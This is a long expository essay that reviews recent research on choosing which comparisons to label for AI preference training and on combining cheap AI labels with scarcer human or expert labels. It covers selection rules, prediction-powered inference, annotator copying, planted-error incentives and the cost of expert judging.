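In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found large savings with two new rules. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they collected responses from 30 language models with half a billion to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated each response's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. They updated the ensemble after each batch of 64 labels.

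Their rules look for one good response and one bad one:

- DeltaUCB compares the top of one response's plausible range with the bottom of another's, and picks the pair with the largest gap.
- Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random value from each response's range and takes the response with the highest value. It then draws again and takes the one with the lowest.

Suppose the ensemble gives four responses these scores:

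| Response | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.3 to −0.7 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.7 to 0.7 |

DeltaUCB picks B and D, whose gap could be as large as 4.2. DRTS usually pairs A or B with C or D, and its random draws vary the pairs. InfoMax, an older rule that selects only the most uncertain comparison, picks C and D, the two poor responses. In the experiment, InfoMax also favoured small, old models, whose quality was erratic.

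Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's choices to train a chatbot by direct preference optimization and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The last column shows the average scores, out of five, that an AI judge gave the preferred and rejected responses.

| Rule | Chatbot | Reward model | Preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
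| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 | 4.5 and 3.6 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 | 3.7 and 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 | 4.9 and 4.6 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 | 4.8 and 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 | 4.7 and 2.1 |
| DeltaQwen | 13.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 and 2.9 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, the new rules produced better chatbots than 60,000 randomly chosen pairs did. About half of the average gain with DRTS came from one test, AlpacaEval. Without that test, the gain was still 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random selection.

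The evidence that the two new rules produce better reward models is weaker. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the rules with five random seeds, the chatbot gains held up at 11.4 and 10.1 points, but the reward-model gains fell to 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as the single result for random selection. They had also tuned the ensemble's settings separately for each rule and each purpose, which a team paying for human labels could seldom afford.

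DeltaQwen is the most awkward competitor because it uses no labels. It pairs each response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Training on these pairs produced the best chatbot in the table but the worst reward model. DeltaQwen also did much worse when the researchers replaced direct preference optimization with two related training methods, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

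Generating 30 responses to every prompt took 600 GPU hours, or about 1.2 seconds per response. Choosing the pairs and updating the ensemble took 32 hours. Together, these steps would take about 104 hours for 10,000 prompts. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, so 60,000 prompts would take about 40 hours. The new rules therefore add 64 GPU hours, or about $200, and save 50,000 labels, so they save money if a label costs more than 0.4 cents.

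For a reward model, the new rules needed 40,000 labels to match the full dataset, so they would save only 20,000. Using them would also require generating four times as many responses as for the chatbot. By the same calculation, the break-even price rises to about six cents per label, but an expert's label would still cost much more.

With an AI judge, choosing comparisons can take more computation than it saves. The 235-billion-parameter judge in this experiment took about 2.4 GPU seconds to score a pair. Avoiding 50,000 of its labels would save only 33 GPU hours, about half of what the selection adds.

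### Thirty times fewer labels in a maze

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) consider records that contain no rewards. The system chooses some recorded steps for labelling, trains a reward model on the labels, and uses it to estimate the rewards of the other steps.

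Their method, SURE, gives each unlabelled step the score

ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²)

Here σ is the reward model's uncertainty about the step, and ρ measures how likely the step is to lead somewhere valuable. To estimate ρ, the system finds the steps with the highest value under its current policy. It then calculates each candidate's successor features, which are the sum of the features expected after that step under the policy, with later features weighted less. If these resemble the features of the high-value steps, ρ is high. ρ also depends slightly on how common the step is in the record, in case the current values are wrong.

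Multiplying the two quantities avoids the mistake of the food-collecting robot that asked about a pear it could not reach. The product is low for any step in a dead end, however uncertain its reward, and for steps on a promising route whose rewards the model already predicts with little uncertainty.

In the larger of two mazes, the record contained about four million steps. These are the approximate numbers of labels each rule needed to reach 90% of the performance possible with every step labelled:

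| Rule | Labels |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 108,000 |
| Uncertainty alone | 101,000 |
| Reachability alone | 84,000 |
| Lindner and colleagues' method, adapted | 25,000 |
| SURE | 3,600 |

SURE used about 20 times as much computation as random selection and saved about 104,400 labels. If the random run's computation costs C, the break-even price is

19C / 104,400, or about C / 5,500

Zhang and colleagues report the ratio of computation but not C itself. Suppose the random run takes ten hours on a computer that rents for 41 cents an hour, the price Althammer and colleagues used for a machine without a GPU. SURE then breaks even at less than a tenth of a cent per label, while two seconds of work at the US minimum wage cost 0.4 cents. If the random run took 1,000 hours, the break-even price would be about seven cents, still less than the cost of ten seconds of an expert's time at $90 an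 hour.

However, the maze is unusually favourable to careful selection because the system gets a reward only for reaching the goal, so most randomly chosen labels provide little information. The labels were also exact rewards from a simulator, not human comparisons.

On another task, making a simulated animal run, SURE's saving in labels depended on how good the result had to be. Reaching 80% of full performance took about 600 labels with SURE and 720 with random selection. Reaching 95% took 1,420 with SURE and 14,120 with random selection. A team that needs only a rough result may therefore gain little from a rule that saves 90% of the labels at a higher standard.

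### Fisher information for the last layer

Some selection rules need very little computation. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies a standard method from experimental design to the last layer of a reward model. The system treats the earlier layers as fixed while choosing queries, so the reward is a weighted sum of features, like the one the robots used.

Fisher information measures how precisely a set of comparisons would determine the weights:

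F = sum of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

For each comparison, d is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The product d dᵀ is a table with one entry for every pair of features. The rule, called D-optimal design, looks for the batch of comparisons that gives F the largest determinant. Past-aware D-optimal design also counts the information from earlier labels.

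Suppose there are two features and the batch already contains an even comparison with d = (2, 0). Adding another copy leaves the determinant at zero, because neither comparison provides information about the second weight. Adding an even comparison with d = (0, 1) instead raises it to 0.25. Adding a comparison with d = (0, 3), in which one response has a 95% chance of winning, raises it to 0.43. The rule can therefore choose a comparison with a fairly predictable answer if the responses differ enough in a feature that the batch provides little information about.

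Checking every possible batch would take too long, so Shen and colleagues estimate how much each comparison contributes to the determinant of the whole pool and take the highest-ranked ones. Because this shortcut ranks comparisons separately, the batch can still include two that are nearly identical.

One study compared eight selection methods on two datasets, using responses from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. The two D-optimal methods ranked responses most accurately and gave the most stable results. Smaller batches, down to 125 labels, worked better than larger ones. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts also helped, although people may find such comparisons harder to judge.

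Retraining the small reward model on 10,000 labels took a few minutes. Even if each of 80 rounds took five minutes of GPU time, retraining would cost about $20 in total, or 0.2 cents per label. Generating the candidate responses would cost extra. Existing reward models supplied the labels. The researchers tested how well the new model ranked responses, but not how well it worked for training a policy.

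*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that D-optimal design can waste labels. Suppose the estimated difference between two responses' scores is 3, give or take 2, so the estimate is imprecise but the winner is clear. For another pair, the difference is 0.2, give or take 0.5, so the estimate is more precise but either response could be better. A rule for predicting every winner should select the second pair, even though D-optimal design may select the first. In tests on real preference datasets, rules based on this idea did better than existing methods.

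### Why the results conflict

These rules contradict each other. DeltaUCB chooses comparisons with the largest possible gap in quality, while *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends near-ties whose winner is unknown. They differ partly because they use the labels for different purposes.

A reward model learns little from a comparison whose winner it can already predict. Direct preference optimization can still use that comparison, because it trains the chatbot to write more like the good response and less like the bad one. DeltaQwen is the clearest example, because it trains a good chatbot without collecting any preference judgments. Some of the saving in *ActiveUltraFeedback* therefore comes from better examples rather than more informative judgments.

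The purpose of the comparisons also helps explain the mixed results of double Thompson sampling, which tends to compare two strong responses. It did well in Dwaracherla and colleagues' 2024 experiment, where the reward model had to pick the best of 100 responses, but did worse than random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the chatbot needed examples of what to avoid.

But Oh and colleagues also used direct preference optimization and chose pairs with large differences in reward. Their candidates were much less varied, because one small model wrote all the responses to each prompt, and this left little contrast to select for. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest of their 30 models, DRTS did much worse, but with the five largest and five smallest it remained competitive with the full set.

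Variety can't be the whole explanation, since Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved their large saving with 16 responses from a single model. Their rule kept every prompt, whereas Oh and colleagues' rule discarded prompts with low entropy. Entropy is a poor measure of uncertainty about preferences. A request for a birthday poem has high entropy because the model could write many different poems, even if it can already predict which ones people will prefer.

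Choosing prompts can work if the score measures what a label would change. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn mathematics by treating their most common answer as correct. The researchers supplied the true answers to some problems. Suppose five of a model's eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other three are right. The true answer reverses the training signal for all eight. If all eight are wrong, the true answer only cancels a misleading signal.

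Choosing problems by the size of this correction improved training the most. Training still collapsed when the researchers chose problems at random or by the spread of the model's answers. Calculating the correction exactly requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the correction. With true answers for 20% of the problems, their method consistently beat training without any true answers.

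Better estimates of uncertainty are probably useful but not enough by themselves. InfoMax used the same kind of ensemble as DRTS and DeltaUCB, yet the chatbot trained with it was worse than the one trained on random pairs. In the maze, choosing by uncertainty alone saved only about 7% of the labels.

A separate reward model may also make each label more valuable. In SURE, a few thousand labels determine the estimated rewards for millions of steps. In the DeepMind experiment, each label improves a model that then scores many new responses. Oh and colleagues' policy learns only from the labelled pairs, so a well-chosen label has less influence. Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results when they trained without a reward model. That supports using one, but they did not compare selection rules with and without a reward model, so it does not show that selection works better with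 one.

The apparent conflict is partly due to different baselines. The DeepMind team measured its tenfold saving against offline training. Oh and colleagues' random selection baseline already used fresh responses from the current model, so it had much of the advantage that offline training lacked. Singhal and colleagues made a comparison closer to Oh and colleagues' and found smaller savings.

The number of labels explains less, since Oh and colleagues used about 10,000 prompts in each experiment, while the gains in *ActiveUltraFeedback* appeared with 5,000 to 10,000 labels and the DeepMind team's tenfold saving appeared with fewer than 20,000.

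Oh and colleagues suggest instead that pretrained models already know so much that they need only a little steering, which random examples can provide. This fits their seven-billion-parameter model, which improved only slightly with either method, but it fits their smaller models less well. On the harmlessness prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection raised the win rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 85%, while the selection rule reached only 66%. That model still had plenty to learn, and it learned less from the examples the rule chose. The DeepMind team also started from a pretrained model, with nine billion parameters, and still made large gains.

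Response variety is the easiest of these explanations to test. Researchers could run Oh and colleagues' selection rule on the 30-model pool from *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and run DRTS on responses from a single small model. Both teams have published their code, and an AI judge could supply the labels for a first test.

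## Dividing labels between people and AI

A good selection rule reduces the number of human labels a project needs. An AI judge can replace nearly all of them, because each of its labels may cost about a hundredth as much as a person's. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI labels for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, a task on which people often disagree.

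They collected about 278,000 comments from the accounts of six political parties and used a language model to pick out the 26,000 or so that mentioned immigration. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these, and GPT-5.2 labelled them all. Both were asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

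The researchers then trained small classifiers on each set of labels, starting from four encoders, which are pretrained models that turn text into numbers. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which reflects both missed comments and false alarms and gives the rarer hostile comments the same weight as the others. A perfect classifier scores 1. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
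|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $29 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |

With equal numbers of labels, classifiers trained on AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels on three encoders, and better on ModernGBERT. With the larger set of AI labels, they did better than those trained on human labels on three encoders, at about a tenth of the cost. On german-bert, the human labels still gave better results, and adding more AI labels made the classifier worse.

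The human labels were at a disadvantage because only one crowdworker labeled each training comment, and crowdworkers often disagreed. Asking three people about each comment would have tripled the cost but might have produced a better classifier. Hakimi and colleagues did not test this.

The wording of the task also mattered. When GPT-5.2 judged hostility in a single step, it flagged 30% of the comments instead of 22%, partly because it tended to treat any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile. The crowdworkers had also agreed poorly in a pilot that used a single question.

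The researchers tried four selection rules, including Houlsby and colleagues' information-gain criterion, with up to 530 labels. None reliably beat random selection, whether people or AI supplied the labels. Picking the comments with the most uncertain labels came out slightly ahead in most comparisons. The first language model had already discarded more than 90% of the comments as irrelevant, which may have left little room for the selection rules to improve on random selection.

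### What the test labels can show

People still supplied the test labels. Three or six crowdworkers labelled each of the 1,200 comments set aside for evaluation, and the majority decided the final label. An expert who relabelled 120 of these comments without seeing the crowd's answers agreed with the majority on 88%. The researchers had used GPT-5.2's single-question labels to make sure the 5,000 comments included enough hostile ones, so the test set was not a purely random sample.

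Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and classifiers trained on human labels both raised about 2.1 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed. The ratio was 3.2 for classifiers trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Both AI models flagged far more comments about border control than the crowdworkers did.

The classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Depending on the encoder, 11–30% of errors had confidence above 90% when the classifier was trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% when it was trained on Qwen's, compared with 2–14% for human labels. If a platform sent only low-confidence decisions to human moderators, the moderators would see a smaller share of the mistakes.

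### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Hakimi and colleagues compared training sets that came entirely from people or entirely from AI. For measuring an average, such as the share of a chatbot's responses that people find acceptable, a mixture can be better than either. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the estimate

mean AI label + mean (human label − AI label)

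Human and AI labels can be combined by adding two means. The first is the average AI label over a large pool that only the AI has labelled. The second is the average difference between human and AI labels on a small random sample that both have labelled, and it corrects the AI's bias. The breast cancer trial I-SPY 2 combined early MRI scans with later surgical results for a similar reason.

Suppose an AI judge accepts 66% of 100,000 responses. People check another 400, chosen at random, and find that the judge wrongly accepted 20 and wrongly rejected four. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore too high by 16 in 400, or four percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 62%.

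The variance of the estimate is

σ²(human − AI) / n + σ²(AI) / N

where n is the number of responses that people checked and N is the size of the pool. With human labels alone, the variance would be σ²(human) / n. In the example, the human labels have a standard deviation of 0.49 and the differences have one of 0.24. Half the standard deviation means a quarter of the variance, so the 400 checks give about as precise an estimate as 1,600 human labels without the AI.

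This saving requires many AI labels. With only 1,000, most of the variance would come from the second term, and the 400 checks would be worth about 640 human labels.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and their method gives valid confidence intervals however poor the AI's labels are. But those intervals can be wider than those from human labels alone. For example, if an AI judge guessed at random, subtracting its labels would only add noise.

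*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the AI labels an adjustable weight, λ:

mean human label + λ × (mean AI label in the pool − mean AI label in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimate. With plentiful AI labels and the best possible λ, the share of human labels saved is r², where r is the correlation between the human and AI labels. A correlation of 0.5 saves only 25% of the human labels, and saving 75% takes a correlation of 0.87.

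For comparisons of chatbot responses, people's inconsistency limits how many human labels an AI judge can save. The results of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested that each answer matches a stable preference only about 80% of the time. If two chatbots were evenly matched, even the labels of an AI judge that knew every stable preference would have a correlation of only 0.6 with people's answers, so the judge could save at most 36% of the human labels.

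### Deciding which tasks need more checking

A company that uses AI labels usually wants to estimate many averages, and the AI may be reliable for some and poor for others. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a fixed number of human labels among such tasks. They define a task's difficulty, A, as the variance that remains after the best use of the AI labels. If the difficulties were known, the best number of human labels for each task would be proportional to

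√(w × A / c)

where w is the task's importance and c is the cost of one label.

If two equally important tasks have difficulties of 4 and 1 and share 30 labels, the rule assigns 20 labels to the harder task and 10 to the easier one, for a total variance of 4/20 + 1/10 = 0.30. An even split gives 0.33 and would need about 33 labels to reach 0.30. The best division saves only about 10% of the labels, even when one task is four times as difficult as the other.

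In practice, nobody knows the difficulties before collecting any labels. Ye and colleagues therefore start with three human labels per task and estimate each difficulty from the differences between the human and AI labels. They then assign each new label to the task with the highest value of

w × (estimated A + allowance for uncertainty) / (c × n²)

where n is the number of human labels the task already has. The allowance shrinks as labels accumulate. Without it, a hard task whose first three answers happened to agree would look easy and might get few further labels.

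The method was tested on 100 simulated questions and on a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents. In the survey, GPT-4.1-mini predicted each respondent's answers from a profile of them. The method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in the simulation and up to 4.5% fewer in the survey. Both the method and the even split used the AI correction, so these savings come only from dividing the labels better.

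Much greater savings weren't possible in the survey. Even knowing every difficulty in advance would have saved only 10–12% compared with an even split that ignored the AI. For 21 of the 68 questions, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same answer for every respondent, so those answers couldn't show how people differ. The respondents were also inconsistent. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, their average agreement was 0.82 with their own earlier answers and 0.76 with the AI's predictions.

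With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate than Ye and colleagues' method. The main problem was with questions that had two possible answers. If most of the early respondents happened to choose the same answer, the estimated difficulty fell, and the method stopped collecting labels for that question while its estimate was still poor. A project with a small budget should probably divide its labels evenly, unless some answers matter or cost much more than others. When Ye and colleagues invented large differences in importance or cost, their method reduced the error by up to 40%.

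### When annotators copy the AI

All of these corrections assume that people form their own opinions. Many labelling tools show annotators the AI's answer first and ask them to revise it, which seems like an easy way to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this approach with 410 crowdworkers, most of whom labelled quotes from community discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote from a list of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

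Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When people could see GPT-4's choices, the share rose to 81–87%. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. People also took longer with suggestions, averaging 66–79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

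The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unassisted annotators found only four quotes in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, but annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions in the text found 19. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the assisted labels instead of the independent ones, its average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

Some of the suggestions may have been right. With 20 themes to consider, unassisted annotators could easily overlook one. But labels that people have partly copied from an AI can't measure how often that AI is wrong.

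Copying is especially harmful to the prediction-powered estimate. In the earlier example, suppose the annotators see the AI judge's answers and notice only half of its mistakes. They would find ten wrong acceptances and two wrong rejections, so the estimate would be 64% instead of 62%. The differences between their labels and the judge's would also vary less, so the margin of error would shrink from 2.4 percentage points to 1.7. The result would look more precise, but its confidence interval would no longer include 62%.

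The simplest remedy is to hide the AI's answers from the people whose labels will be used to check the AI. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, this would not have slowed the labelers down. Hiding the answers is less attractive for work such as proofreading a long document, where an AI draft can save a lot of effort.

### Planting errors on purpose

If annotators do see the AI's answers, their pay has to make checking worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying for accuracy works less well as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time and annotators earn a fixed amount for each correct answer. An annotator who accepts every answer will be right 99% of the time. Careful checking can raise this only to 100%, so if checking an answer takes five cents' worth of effort, the payment has to be at least $5 per correct answer. If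 the AI were wrong only 0.1% of the time, the payment would have to be at least $50. Yin, Su and Li prove that more elaborate payments based only on accuracy may slow this growth but can't stop it.

Their solution is to plant errors. In a small, random share of the questions, the system shows a wrong AI answer that already has a known correction, and annotators earn a bonus for fixing it. Annotators know how common these questions are but not which ones they are. If 5% of questions contain a planted error and the bonus is $1, careful checking is worth an average of five cents per question, however accurate the AI is. The bonuses also cost the buyer at most five cents per question on average, instead of $5.

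Planted errors also show what share of mistakes the annotators catch. Yin and colleagues divide the measured difference between the human and AI labels by this detection rate. In the chatbot example, the annotators who noticed half of the mistakes measured a difference of two percentage points. Dividing by one half restores the true difference of four points and the estimate of 62%.

Planted errors work only if they are as hard to notice as real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI actually made and people later corrected. Artificially altering the AI's answers is easier on a large scale, but annotators may learn to recognise the alterations. If they could spot every planted error without checking the answer, they would have no reason to check anything else. Planted questions also take annotators' time without producing new labels.

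In a simulation based on a survey about the 2020 US election, the method matched the precision of the alternatives with about 80% less money. The simulated annotators adjusted their effort exactly as the theory assumes, so the saving with real people could be much smaller. When the simulated annotators responded only 25–75% as strongly to the bonus, the method still gave narrower confidence intervals than the alternatives.

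### Whose preferences get the human labels

Six people, most of them white and all living in Germany, supplied every human label in the TikTok study. A system that serves many kinds of people also has to decide whom to ask, because an AI may predict some people's preferences better than others'.

Assigning human labels where they reduce average error most can leave a whole group without any. Suppose two groups have 100 comparisons each, and the AI's error averages 0.20 per comparison for the first group and 0.19 for the second. If 100 human labels are available, giving them all to the first group reduces total error the most, by 20 units, but leaves the second group with none. An even split would reduce total error by 19.5 units and help both groups.

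Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a selection rule that can take this into account. An AI model first predicts every person's preferences from a profile. The rule then gives each comparison a priority of roughly

s × w × (U + 0.5)^(a − 1)

Here s is the expected squared error of the AI's prediction, which the researchers estimate with three larger models. The weight w can favour a chosen group. U measures how accurately the current labels represent a person, and is 1 when the labels are perfect. Setting a to 1 ignores U and maximises the weighted average, while lower values of a favour people whom the AI represents poorly.

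They tested the rule on fictional people with synthetic preferences, using the dataset's own labels in place of human answers. The table shows U as a percentage for one collection of profiles after they replaced 20% of the AI labels. The priority group was a random tenth of the people and had twice the usual weight in the last row.

| How the rule chose comparisons | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
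|---|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Largest average gain (a = 1) | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Priority group and poorly served people favoured (a = −5) | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Here the average-gain rule helped the worst-served people more than most, because the AI made larger errors about them and so their labels were more valuable. The rule could still neglect a group in cases like the two-group example, or when every model misjudges the group in the same way, so the rule underestimates the error.

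Doubling the weight of the priority group had a much larger effect than lowering a. With a at 1, doubling the weight directed more than a third of the labels to this group, which is a tenth of the people, and left fewer for poorly served people outside it. Lowering a to −5 reversed part of that shift. Lowering a on its own raised the score of the worst-served tenth by at most 0.3 percentage points. The effect was small because, at a = −5, the formula gives someone with a score of 77% only about 26% more priority than someone with a score of 82%.

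Ding and colleagues then trained chatbots on the mixed labels and measured how well they predicted preferences in new comparisons. With the settings in the last row, replacing 20% of the AI labels gave 75–86% of the average improvement from replacing them all. A rule that chose the comparisons the AI was least certain about gave 40–49%.

The choice of whom to favour mattered much less after training. In the two collections where the researchers varied the settings, the scores for everyone, for the worst-served tenth and for the priority group each changed by at most 0.13 percentage points. This may be because the priority group was chosen at random, so its members had no distinctive preferences for the chatbot to learn. A minority with shared preferences might gain or lose more.

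Thirteen people also ranked the chatbots' responses to 96 prompts. On average, they ranked the chatbot trained with 20% of the labels replaced about as high as the one trained entirely on the dataset's labels, although they ranked the latter first more often. They judged how well each response suited a fictional person, so the rankings do not show whether real members of a neglected group would be better served.

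## Larger models and tasks that take experts longer to judge

The human labels in the TikTok study cost about eight cents each. Labels for professional work can cost a thousand times as much, because the annotator has to be a lawyer, a nurse or an engineer and read a whole piece of work before judging it. As models take on longer tasks, developers will probably need more of these labels.

### More than an hour per comparison

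OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work. In one task, a sound technician must draw a stage plan for a touring band from a description of what each musician plays and needs to hear. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's finished work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

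The 220 tasks graded this way took professionals an average of 404 minutes each to complete, worth $361 at median wages. (Another table in the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five.) The average comparison took more than an hour. Experts grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes, worth $86. They spend part of that time understanding the request and the reference files, which they have to do only once per task. Asking one expert to compare several outputs for the same task should therefore cost less per comparison than using a new task each time.

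Judging limits how much a fast model can save. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, finished a task in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as a professional. Suppose an expert reviews each result and redoes the task unless the model's work is better than a professional's, which it was 39% of the time. The average task then takes

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which is only 11% less than doing everything by hand. A better model reduces the last term but not the 109 minutes. If the model always won, reviewing would account for almost all the time that remained.

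Collecting 1,000 preference comparisons takes about 17 hours if each takes one minute and 1,000 hours if each takes an hour. At $90 an hour, the cost rises from $1,500 to $90,000. At that rate, a $500,000 contract could buy about 5,500 hour-long comparisons, roughly a quarter of the number that Google DeepMind's label-saving procedure used.

The labels are still noisy. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie as half an agreement with either preference. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they preferred it to the professional's in about 23% of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. It agreed with them less about the work of strong OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output.

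### Current models and longer tasks

The models in that study are now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives the same tasks to current models and compares the models' work with one another, so its ratings do not show how often they beat a professional. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856.

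These are Elo ratings, which follow the Bradley–Terry formula, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Claude Opus 5.5 should therefore win 82% of comparisons with the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is rated 1600, and about ten comparisons would be enough to show that it is better. It should beat Muse Wonder Full only 51.3% of the time, and confirming that lead by comparing the two directly would take about 6,000 comparisons. At an hour per comparison, that is three years of one expert's working time.

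The tasks that models can complete are also getting longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this by the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

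The 27 hours are the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model spends working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly depended on how the human times were estimated. The horizons themselves, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Better measurements are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

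If judging took about 27% of the working time, as in GDPval, an expert would need more than seven hours to judge the result of a 27-hour task. Most of METR's tasks don't need an expert judge because a program can check the answer. But METR has found that agents do substantially worse when the scoring covers the work as a whole, so work that passes a program's check isn't always good.

AI judges may not be able to make up for a shortage of expert time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of METR's new tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Experts are therefore still needed for some of the tasks that take up most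 of their time.

### What an unreliable answer is worth

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and an annotator is right with probability p. The answer then provides

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table shows how quickly this falls as accuracy declines.

| Accuracy | Bits per answer | Hours per bit, at one hour per answer |
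|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 65% | 0.07 | 15 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 139 |

When an annotator's accuracy is near 50%, the information they provide is proportional to the square of their margin over guessing. Someone who is right 55% of the time beats guessing by 5 percentage points, and someone who is right 65% of the time beats it by 15, so the first provides about a ninth as much information as the second.

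An aid that raises experts' accuracy from 65% to 75% makes each answer 2.9 times as informative, so it is worth using even if it doubles the time per answer. In 1,000 hours, unaided experts who take an hour per question would provide at most 66 bits. If the aid doubled their time per question, they would answer only 500 questions but could provide up to 94 bits.

Developers could instead ask more people the same question. If each person is right 65% of the time, a majority vote of three people is right 72% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 76% of the time. Five hours of voting therefore achieve about as much on one question as two hours with the aid. Voting also helps only to the extent that people make different mistakes.

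The same arithmetic gives a rough value for the GDPval labels. If experts make independent mistakes and ties are ignored, 70.8% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time, so an expert label is worth 0.33 bits. The automated grader would then be right about 74% of the time, and its label would be worth 0.18 bits. An expert label would therefore be worth nearly two automated labels, which is a small advantage for a label that costs $86. But the advantage grows with repetition, because a second expert adds a new opinion, while running the same grader again mostly repeats its mistakes. A few expert labels can also correct the grader's average bias, as in prediction-powered inference.

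### Aids that make judging faster or more accurate

Courts in Los Angeles are a good test of AI assistance because they already have too much to read. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and the documents average 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 requests that the court had granted and found that the court should have refused 4% outright and reduced the award in another 10%.

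They built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the original documents. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The assistant therefore passes the test easily, since it both improved accuracy and saved time.

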